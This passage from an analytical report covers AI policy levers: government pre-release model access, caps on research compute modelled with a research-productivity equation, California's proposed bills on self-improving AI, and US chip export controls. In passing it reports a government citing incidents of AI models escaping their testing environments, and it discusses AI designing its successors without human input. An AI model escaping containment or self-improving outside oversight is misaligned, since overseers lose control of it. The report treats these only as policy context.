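An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Because the access period ends at release, officials don't need an estimate of effective compute to know when to test. They would need one to plan their workload, since better algorithms let companies release strong models more often. It is less clear how officials decide which models count as leading, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

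On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Because the action targeted two particular models, it looks more like a response to what they could do, or what officials feared they could do, than to a growth rate. This is only an inference. If it is right, a better estimate of algorithmic efficiency would not have changed the department's decision, but a trusted test of the two models before their release might have.

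## Limiting how much computing power goes into AI research

A limit on the size of training runs would leave companies free to look for better algorithms, which also takes a lot of computing power because researchers test ideas by training many smaller models and comparing the results. McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with fairly small training runs, which suggests that this work can achieve a lot. A government that wants AI to develop more slowly might therefore cap the research compute share, the fraction of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable.

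The regulator has to decide whether to cap the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, and how low to set the cap. A 5% cap costs a company far more than a 20% cap. How much more it slows AI depends on how far research progress falls when experiments get less computing power. METR's sensitivity analysis showed that estimates of this effect barely change forecasts while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both grow quickly. A cap would hold back the computing power available for research, so the size of this effect could determine whether the cap works.

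### How progress responds to experiments

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into new knowledge. Applied to AI, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of algorithmic efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to experiments. If *λ* is 1, halving the computing power halves progress, and if *λ* is near 0, halving it makes almost no difference. The exponent *β* (beta) is how much harder each improvement makes it to find the next one.

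A tenfold cut in *E* immediately multiplies the rate of progress by 10^(−*λ*). Progress continues at half its former rate if *λ* is low (0.3), and at about an eighth if *λ* is high (0.9). *β* doesn't affect this first drop, but it matters later, because a company that has made fewer discoveries has more easy ones left, which partly makes up for the lost experiments.

Past trends provide little information about *λ* separately from *β*. When computing power grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*, so researchers can estimate only the ratio from the historical record. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that ratio at about 0.95 for OpenAI. A *λ* of 0.9 with a *β* of 0.95 would fit, as would a *λ* of 0.3 with a *β* of 0.32. Both pairs would have produced the same steady trend, but they imply very different responses to a sudden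 cut in computing power.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this equation to work out what happens to the time horizon if companies can't keep expanding their computing power. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, and that the split of computing power between training and experiments stays fixed. Since 2019 the time horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon.

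Treating experiments as the only input rules out a runaway in which AI researchers improve software ever faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their model valid only until such a runaway begins. This seriously limits the model's usefulness to a regulator, because a cap on computing power is mainly meant to prevent a runaway.

Their result also requires that, with algorithms held fixed, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after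 an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. Tenfold more compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because the gains level off slightly for the largest models and the test covers only two families. The test also provides no evidence about *λ*, because it compares models of different sizes, whereas *λ* describes how quickly researchers find better methods.

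Whitfill and colleagues used the same data to estimate algorithmic progress. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then removed the part due to larger training runs. That left growth of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate from text prediction. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so it includes Ho's later guess of 10-fold.

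The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are even longer, and a week-long time horizon comes seven years late instead of two. The forecast is already dated because it starts from a seven-month doubling time, and METR's latest figure is about half that.

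A cap on the research share works differently from a slowdown in growth. Suppose a cap cuts a company's research compute by a factor *k*, but its total computing power keeps growing by a factor *g* each year. Research compute drops once and then grows at the old rate. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, the time horizon eventually returns to its old pace, with a lasting delay of

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log k}{\log g}\ \text{years}$$

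If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold cut leads to a final delay of two and a half years. *λ* has no effect on the final delay, but it determines how quickly the delay builds up. The shortfall in algorithmic efficiency reaches half its final size, on a logarithmic scale, after about a year and a half if *λ* is 0.9, and after more than three years if it is 0.3. A government that wants a delay over the next year would get much less of one if *λ* is 0.3.

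The regulator would have to keep tightening the cap to slow progress permanently. Even to hold research compute constant, it would have to cut the permitted share by about a fifth every quarter.

### If companies lose nine-tenths of it

Simulations from July 2026 test a harsher policy with a modified version of the AI Futures Model. In one case, a company's research compute stops growing. In the other, it falls tenfold and then stops growing, with the cut spread evenly over experiments, AI research agents and training runs. Getting from one capability milestone to the next takes about six times as long in the second case as in the first (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

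The modification corrects how most timeline models calculate effective compute. These models multiply all the training compute a company has used by its latest algorithmic efficiency, which works well enough for smooth trends but not for a sudden cut in compute. If a timeline model applies the cut to past training too, it overstates the slowdown, because the company still has its best AI model. If it leaves past training intact, it understates the slowdown, because an algorithm discovered in 2027 can't improve training done in 2025. The modified version applies each discovery only to later training.

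In this version, progress first slows tenfold, because the company is doing a tenth as much training. It then partly recovers as better algorithms make each calculation count for more. The slowdown settles at

$$N = 10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

If new ideas get harder to find very quickly (a large *β*), the company never recovers and the slowdown stays near tenfold. If they barely get harder to find, the slowdown settles at 10^*λ*, the same as the drop in research effort. The table uses a ratio of 0.95 between *λ* and *β*.

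| *λ* | Algorithmic progress just after a tenfold cut | Overall slowdown after progress settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% of the former rate | 2.9 times |
| 0.6 | 25% | 5.7 times |
| 0.9 | 13% | 8.9 times |

The simulated median of six therefore corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.6, and the 80% interval to about 0.4 to 0.8. This conversion is rough because the simulations vary several parameters at once. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the current rate of algorithmic progress, and the other main factor is how progress responds to experiment compute. The modellers estimated that response by polling AI researchers, who presumably have little experience working with a tenth of their usual computing power.

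### Whether labour can replace experiments

The poll can't settle the matter, because researchers disagree about what happens when labour is plentiful and computing power is scarce. Some think that people or AI agents can make up for lost experiments by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models and learning more from each result. Others think that nobody knows whether an idea works until they have tried it, and that small tests can mislead. Ho's examples of improvements that helped mainly at large scale support the second view.

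In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation by replacing *E* with *E*^(1−*α*)*L*^*α*, where *L* is research labour and *α* (alpha) is its weight. They use an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI. With that weight, a company could fully offset a tenfold cut in experiments with about three times as much labour. Hiring that many expert researchers would be very hard, but it might be easier to run more AI agents.

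The equation's form allows extra labour to substitute for experiments, however scarce experiments become. If labour and experiments are instead complements, like cooks and ovens, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. The AI Futures Model is close to this view. It is mainly about the period when AI does most of the research, and in that period research progress depends almost entirely on experiment compute.

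It is hard to tell from past data which of the two views is right, because leading companies expanded their staff and computing power together. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. The two views predict nearly the same effect from a mild slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of computing power would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% if the model includes labour, and by 50% if it doesn't. The predictions diverge only when one input falls far behind the other, which hasn't yet happened at a leading company but could happen under a strict cap.

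But AI agents also need computing power, so if a cap covers all research compute, any agents a company adds use up part of the same allowance. A tenfold cut would then reduce experiments and AI labour together. Once AI does most of the research, progress would fall by nearly the full factor of 10^*λ*, whether or not labour can replace experiments. A cap on experiments alone might achieve very little if labour can replace them, so a regulator who is unsure has a good reason to cap total research compute.

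### Proposals to pace AI research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, offers four ways to pace this research within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

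The second option most resembles a cap on research compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from other research. The group assumes that this work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power. If a company currently spends half its computing power on research (an invented figure), these rules amount to a fivefold cut, from 50% to an effective 10%.

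The AI Futures Project used its model to project the effects of the two minimums, but it doesn't claim to have derived the 70% or the 25% from the model. It wants the government to measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust the percentages, so the starting values matter less than they would in a fixed law. It also suggests starting the safety minimum at around 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

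The third option restricts which AI systems can do the research. Companies could use AI for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group says the rule slows progress most when AI is speeding up research rapidly. People who doubt this will happen should expect the rule to be a small burden, so they might accept it without agreeing on any estimate. At lower levels of capability, however, it would allow faster progress than the compute minimums would.

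In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, perhaps to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. It thinks a fixed research share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although that time would be more useful later. A risk limit could allow fast progress while that is safe and slow it when danger rises. But it depends on assessors being able to sensibly estimate an unprecedented risk, and companies would have strong reasons to press them for low estimates.

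The arrival date matters to this group's advice mainly for deciding when to start. Its members agree that strict pacing would be good once AI can do all of a company's programming, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin now, partly because their forecasts differ. *λ* bears instead on how tight the limit should be.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious about limits. It accepts that companies are rapidly automating their research, but thinks nobody knows how much this will accelerate AI or how dangerous it will be. Any slowdown could also delay medical discoveries and economic growth. The institute recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks prove small. These include more openness from companies about research automation and at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for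 AI Standards and Innovation.

Under this plan, limits would come later and only if needed. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety work or products for customers. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

IFP cites METR's forecast of near-complete automation by 2032 as a reason to take the issue seriously. The forecast is close to a background citation, since IFP chose measures that would be worthwhile even if full automation never comes. For the same reason, the measures don't depend on *λ*. Waiting is risky because the analysis behind the thresholds might take too long, especially as IFP also relies on the outdated seven-month doubling time.

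### California's proposed cap

California is closer to adopting a cap. A state report that the governor released in November 2026 recommends a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

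California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading companies devote to self-improving AI. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them.

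Companies would also have to publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would show how each company divides its computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

The accounts differ on how a limit would start. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes limits that the emergency services office could impose only after finding that AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal mentions a cap, as well as a power to set limits after such findings and a review of less burdensome options. If the cap applies from the start, legislators need an estimate of *λ* now to choose a sensible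 number. If it depends on a finding, officials first need a reliable measure of how fast AI is advancing, and *λ* matters only when they set the level.

The cap's effect also depends on which research it covers. If it covers only research done by AI, human researchers could still run experiments with as much computing power as before, so the bill would slow AI progress mainly to the extent that progress depends on AI labour. A cap on all research and development would limit those experiments too.

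The published accounts of the bill mention no timeline model, no value of *λ* and no projected delay. Becker presented the bill as a safeguard against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities", without giving a rate. The governor's office justifies the November recommendations by citing companies' efforts to use AI to build new AI and dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. On this evidence, the estimate of *λ* hasn't influenced California's proposals, even though a cap makes it more relevant than almost any other part of a timeline model.

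State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a separate bill for a temporary pause, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls a moratorium on self-improving AI. Deciding whether to pause takes less knowledge of *λ* than setting a percentage, because a full pause stops the research whatever *λ* is. An estimate of *λ* would become important when the pause ended and the state had to decide how much research to allow.

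### What a wrong estimate would cost

Suppose a company uses half its computing power for research, and a regulator wants to at least halve the company's pace of algorithmic progress. The regulator can cap research at 20% of the company's computing power, which cuts research compute 2.5-fold, or at 5%, which cuts it tenfold. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve immediately after each cap, as a share of the previous rate.

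| True value of *λ* | 20% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 13% |

The 20% cap achieves the aim only if *λ* is above the break-even value of about 0.76. If a regulator also counts the effect of smaller training runs, using the formula for the settled slowdown, the break-even value falls to about 0.6, which is in the middle of the range the July simulations imply. The existing evidence therefore doesn't show which cap to choose, and a better estimate of *λ* would help this regulator a lot.

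If the regulator assumes 0.9 and the true value is 0.3, the 20% cap slows algorithmic progress by only a quarter. The company restricts its research for a safety measure that mostly doesn't work, and the government may put off other precautions because it thinks it has more time than it does.

If the regulator assumes 0.3 and the true value is 0.9, the 5% cap cuts algorithmic progress to an eighth when the looser cap would have been enough. The public waits longer for useful AI, and the United States loses more of its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, so an overly strict cap could erase most of that lead in little more than a year. A government that had expected to lose its lead more slowly might then abandon the cap just as AI became more dangerous.

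A cap could be too strict or too loose, and which mistake is worse depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the lost progress the country could recover later. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable soon will prefer to risk a cap that is too strict. IFP's concern about delayed medical discoveries is a reason to start with a looser cap.

Quarterly reviews would limit the damage from either mistake, but only if officials could tell they had made one. Suppose they want to halve the pace of progress but reduce it by only a quarter. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold in the first three months instead of 1.3-fold, assuming its growth slows in proportion to progress. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. Even after a year, the time horizon would be less than twice as long as planned.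 Officials could be fairly sure how much computing power went into research and still not know how much the cap had slowed progress.

The monthly reports could gradually improve the estimate, because they would record research compute before and after each change in the cap. If the cap changed for all five companies on the same day, researchers would find it hard to separate its effect from everything else happening in AI. Staggering the start by a few months would give them a comparison group, but the companies that started last would have a temporary advantage.

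## Setting export controls on AI chips

A cap on research computing power applies only to companies a government can regulate. To slow developers in other countries, especially China, the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, who can get one, and how often to change the limits. Hardware price-performance is the model component that matters most for these decisions, because a buyer who can't get new chips misses every later improvement.

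### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI measures price-performance by adding up the processing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and dividing by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), the metric BIS now uses in its rules. A chip's TPP is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The growth rate of 49% a year given earlier has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, an older Epoch AI study, found that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40% a year.

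Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. An official who looked only at the first period would have concluded that using old chips was hardly a handicap. The figures also use peak performance from specification sheets, but actual performance depends on software, memory and the links between chips.

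### A penalty that compounds

If chip price-performance improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a buyer limited to year-zero chips pays *g*^*t* times as much as other buyers for the same computing. At 1.4-fold a year, the buyer pays about twice as much after two years and ten times as much after seven. At Epoch's newer rate, the buyer pays 16 times as much after seven years, with a range of 9 to 35.

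The best-known projection of this kind is in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and that Chinese developers get no chips better than those of 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100. He also assumed that the controls are "maximally effective", with no smuggling and no progress by Chinese chipmakers. Under these assumptions, the cost penalty for Chinese developers is nearly fourfold in 2024, fivefold in 2025 and tenfold in 2027. But Scharre also projected that they would trail the leaders by only two to three years in reaching any given capability.

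Both projections can be true because the penalty is the extra cost of matching the leaders today, while the delay is the time needed to match what they did earlier. A developer facing a tenfold penalty can wait until better algorithms have cut the necessary compute tenfold, then pay what the leader originally paid. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, the wait is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log(\text{penalty})}{\log a}\ \text{years}$$

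Scharre assumed that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which gives 2.3 years for a tenfold penalty.

His dollar figures seem to contain a mistake. A model that costs the leaders $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost a restricted developer over $10 billion, and he projects that better algorithms alone will cut this to about $50 million by 2030. That is a 200-fold reduction, but algorithmic efficiency that doubles every 8.4 months gives only a 52-fold reduction over four years, so the cost in 2030 should be about $190 million. The remaining factor of nearly four is what better chips would contribute, and the restricted developer is not supposed to have them. The delay of two to three years still holds after this correction.

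The table applies the formula to a frontier model of 2027, for a developer still using chips from 2020.

| Yearly hardware improvement | Penalty in 2027 | Delay if algorithms improve 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36× | 9 | 3.1 years | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.40× | 11 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 1.49× | 16 | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.66× | 35 | 5.1 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |

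Moving from the lowest hardware rate to the highest quadruples the penalty, but adds only about 15 months to the delay if algorithms improve threefold a year. The delay shrinks by more than half if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead. A government that wants to postpone a particular capability therefore needs the estimate of algorithmic efficiency more than the estimate of price-performance.

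The calculation assumes that restricted developers learn about better algorithms as soon as everyone else does. Scharre notes that some leading companies were already withholding details of their models, which would lengthen the delay. A developer could shorten the delay by spending more than the leader did.

### The projection against events

BIS has tightened the controls and then partly loosened them, although Scharre expected the performance limit to stay where it was because Commerce officials had said it would. Nvidia has also designed chips to fit below the limits. The actual penalty has depended on which chip Chinese companies could buy. The table compares three Nvidia chips with the average AI chip bought in late 2025, using Epoch AI's figures.

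| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Penalty against the average purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| H20 | 0.32 | 7.3 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 2.3 |

The A100's penalty was smaller than the fivefold penalty Scharre projected for 2025, but the penalty was larger than that for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. This figure understates how well the H20 runs finished models, because the chip has fast memory. Epoch warns that its prices are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets.

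Scharre's assumptions imply a delay of about two years for a frontier model of 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, roughly half as long. Faster algorithmic progress could explain the difference. With a sevenfold penalty, the delay is 1.8 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and about ten months if they improve tenfold. But smuggling, rented computing and stockpiles of better chips would also shorten the delay, so we can't infer the rate of algorithmic progress from the difference between the two estimates.

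His forecast of training compute was somewhat early. He projected a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in early 2024, about a year before xAI released Grok-3.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The controls covered a chip if it could perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler told exporters that the United States would no longer aim for a "relative" advantage but for "as large of a lead as possible".

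The choice was between a limit that rises as chips improve and a fixed one. If China could always buy two-year-old chips, its penalty would stay about 2.2-fold at Epoch's growth rate, whereas under a fixed limit it would grow every year. The fixed limit gives the larger lead at any positive growth rate, so an official choosing between the two didn't need to know whether the rate was 36% or 66%. Kendler implicitly assumed that chips would keep improving, but she neither gave nor used a specific rate.

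The size of the rate matters more once the comparison includes the sales American companies lose and the customers Chinese chipmakers gain under a fixed limit. If Chinese chips come to offer more computing per dollar than the best American chip on legal sale, they determine the penalty and the US limit hardly matters. To anticipate this, BIS needs a forecast of Chinese price-performance, which ordinary timeline models don't contain.

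*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), comes closer to using the estimate. In its replies to public comments, BIS attributes the 2022 controls to "the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve sensitive military and surveillance purposes, but it gives no figure for that speed. It adds that it may have to re-evaluate numerical limits over time. One commenter described the compounding penalty, predicting that pressure on China would grow as foreign chips outpaced those its developers could get. BIS acknowledged the comment but made no calculation.

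BIS seems to have based the new limits on products already on the market. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of its banned chips with slower connections to other chips. Scharre reports that Chinese firms bought about 100,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to these chips and added a test of performance density, meaning processing performance relative to a chip's area. Some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying it wanted to catch chips below the old limit that were "still useful for training advanced AI". To do that, BIS had to know what Nvidia was selling, which it could not have learned from a growth estimate.

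### Country allocations and model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Most countries that were neither in a group of close allies nor under arms embargoes would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, worth $1.3 billion at Epoch's 2025 price.

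The allocation counted performance instead of chips or dollars, so better chips would not have loosened it. With Nvidia's newer GB300, a country could have used up the same allocation for about $560 million. The estimated growth in the world's supply of AI computing was more relevant. That supply grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed allocation becomes a smaller share of it, and officials had to decide how small a share a friendly country should have by 2027.

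The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Weights are the internal numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them gets the model's capabilities without paying for training. Ten months earlier, Scharre had recommended adding such a control to the chip limits, because chip controls alone only delay the spread of capabilities. The weight control made an export restriction depend on training compute, but choosing the threshold did not require a price-performance forecast.

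Neither part was in effect long enough to test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally removed most of it, including the weight control, in November 2026. The objections concerned trade and relations with allies, so a different growth rate would probably not have kept the rule in place.

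### Selling the H20 and H200

The Trump administration required a licence for H20 chip sales to China in April 2025. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Epoch estimates that spending on the chip fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. The revenue share is a commercial condition with no evident connection to how fast chips improve.

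On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The President named the two chips before the Bureau published the limits they meet. The rule names both chips as examples and contains no estimate of price-performance.

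BIS did give technological progress as a reason, quoting its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If officials had raised the 2022 limit in line with technology, whether the H200 fell below it would have depended on how they measured progress. Epoch AI estimates that the 16-bit performance of AI chips rises 36% a year. At that rate, the limit of 4,800 would have reached about 13,000 by January 2026, below the H200's TPP of about 15,800. At the 49% rate for performance per dollar, it would have reached 17,500, above the H200's TPP. The break-even rate is about 44% a year. An estimate of progress could therefore have changed this decision, but BIS published no such calculation.

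The reasons on record for easing US controls on H200 exports to China are mainly economic and diplomatic. Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

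The decision cut the penalty from about 7.3-fold with the H20 to 2.3-fold with the H200, or 2.9-fold if the Chinese buyer pays the whole fee. If BIS then left the limit unchanged, price-performance growth of 49% a year would take nearly three years to restore the 7.3-fold penalty.

That assumes Chinese companies can buy as many H200s as they want. The January rule limits Chinese sales of each chip to half the number shipped to American customers, and Beijing has added restrictions to reduce dependence on US technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. For now, Chinese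 policy may restrict these purchases more than the American performance limit does.

### Renting chips abroad, and how often to reset the limit

A Chinese company can also rent computing power in a third country. Scharre pointed out this gap in 2024, and BIS moved to close it on 15 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

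Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives "rapid advancement in cloud computing" as a reason for the rule but, again, gives no rate. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes divisions within the administration over chip sales, and the rule came out the same week as the President's planned visit. Diplomacy may have affected the timing, though the public documents don't establish that.

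The new threshold equals about 760 H200s. At the average price-performance of late 2025, that much computing power would cost a data centre about $8.6 million. If price-performance grew 49% a year, it would cost only $2.6 million three years later, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller customers. To keep covering purchases of the same size, BIS would have to double the threshold about every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). If BIS reviewed it every two years, the threshold would fall behind by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 between reviews, which may be tolerable.

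Raising the threshold would be wrong if BIS wants to deny a fixed amount of computing. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a cluster at the threshold takes about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of that size can do the same training even when it becomes cheaper, and better algorithms make that training more useful. Officials can use price-performance to work out how many more customers a fixed threshold will burden, but they still have to decide whether those customers matter.

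### What DeepSeek's low cost proved

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. DeepSeek had said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million and used roughly 2,000 H800 chips. Many commentators took this as proof that export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had apparently matched American models for far less money.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost was close to an existing trend. He estimated that better algorithms and methods cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the stronger model, for a few tens of millions of dollars about a year earlier. If that means $30 million, a fourfold reduction gives $7.5 million a year later. The 2.8-fold yearly reduction from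 the 2024 study of text prediction gives about $11 million, roughly twice DeepSeek's figure, and the top of that study's range gives $5.7 million.

Amodei supports export controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, so his choice of comparison deserves some caution. But other evidence suggests that large yearly falls in cost are normal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though this is the price of using a model, not of training one. In March 2024, Scharre projected that a developer without new chips could train a model equal to GPT-4 for $7 million that year. Removing the hardware gains he seems to have included by mistake raises this to $14 million. V3 came out that December, and DeepSeek had better chips than he had assumed.

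The episode is also a poor test of the later controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which companies could legally export to China until BIS restricted it in October 2023. The $5.6 million figure excludes earlier experiments and the cost of acquiring chips. The controls could still put Chinese companies at a large disadvantage at the frontier even if they can match a model from several months earlier at low cost, because American companies can use the same efficient methods on many more chips.

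The critics still have a good argument even if DeepSeek isn't exceptional. If Amodei's fourfold rate is right, even a tenfold penalty delays a given capability by only about 20 months. DeepSeek also found some of its efficiency gains on its own, so American secrecy may lengthen the delay less than Scharre suggested. Governments can't rely on chip controls to deny China a capability permanently, however well they enforce them, but they have more reason to keep the controls if their goal is for their own companies to stay ahead.

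The rate of algorithmic progress can also determine which chip to allow. Suppose a government thinks controls are worthwhile only if they delay a given capability by at least a year. By the formula above, the penalty then has to be at least as large as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The H20's 7.3-fold penalty is large enough at the threefold or fourfold rates in this dispute, but too small at Ho's tenfold rate. The H200's 2.3-fold penalty is too small at all three.

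## Estimating how soon a dangerous capability will be widely available

Export controls are meant to keep a rival government behind. Defenders against criminals and terrorists also need to stay ahead, but of many more opponents. Once one company has built a model that can break into well-protected computer networks, for example, others will eventually obtain one that is just as good. How long that takes affects whether a developer should give a new model to trusted users first, and for how long. It also affects whether a government should restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and which cyber and biological defences it should pay for.

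An attacker can train a model, download one or steal one. Timeline models are most useful for predicting when attackers could train their own, which is usually the slowest route.

### The cost of repeating a training run

Training a model to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper because each dollar buys more calculations and better algorithms need fewer of them. The yearly fall in cost, *d*, is therefore the growth in hardware price-performance multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The time for the cost to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

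$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/C_1)}{\log d}\ \text{years}$$

Chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year according to the 2024 study of text prediction. Together, they reduce the cost of training a model with a given capability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after 3.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

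| Algorithmic efficiency | Fall in training cost | $100 million falls to $1 million in | $100 million falls to $10,000 in |
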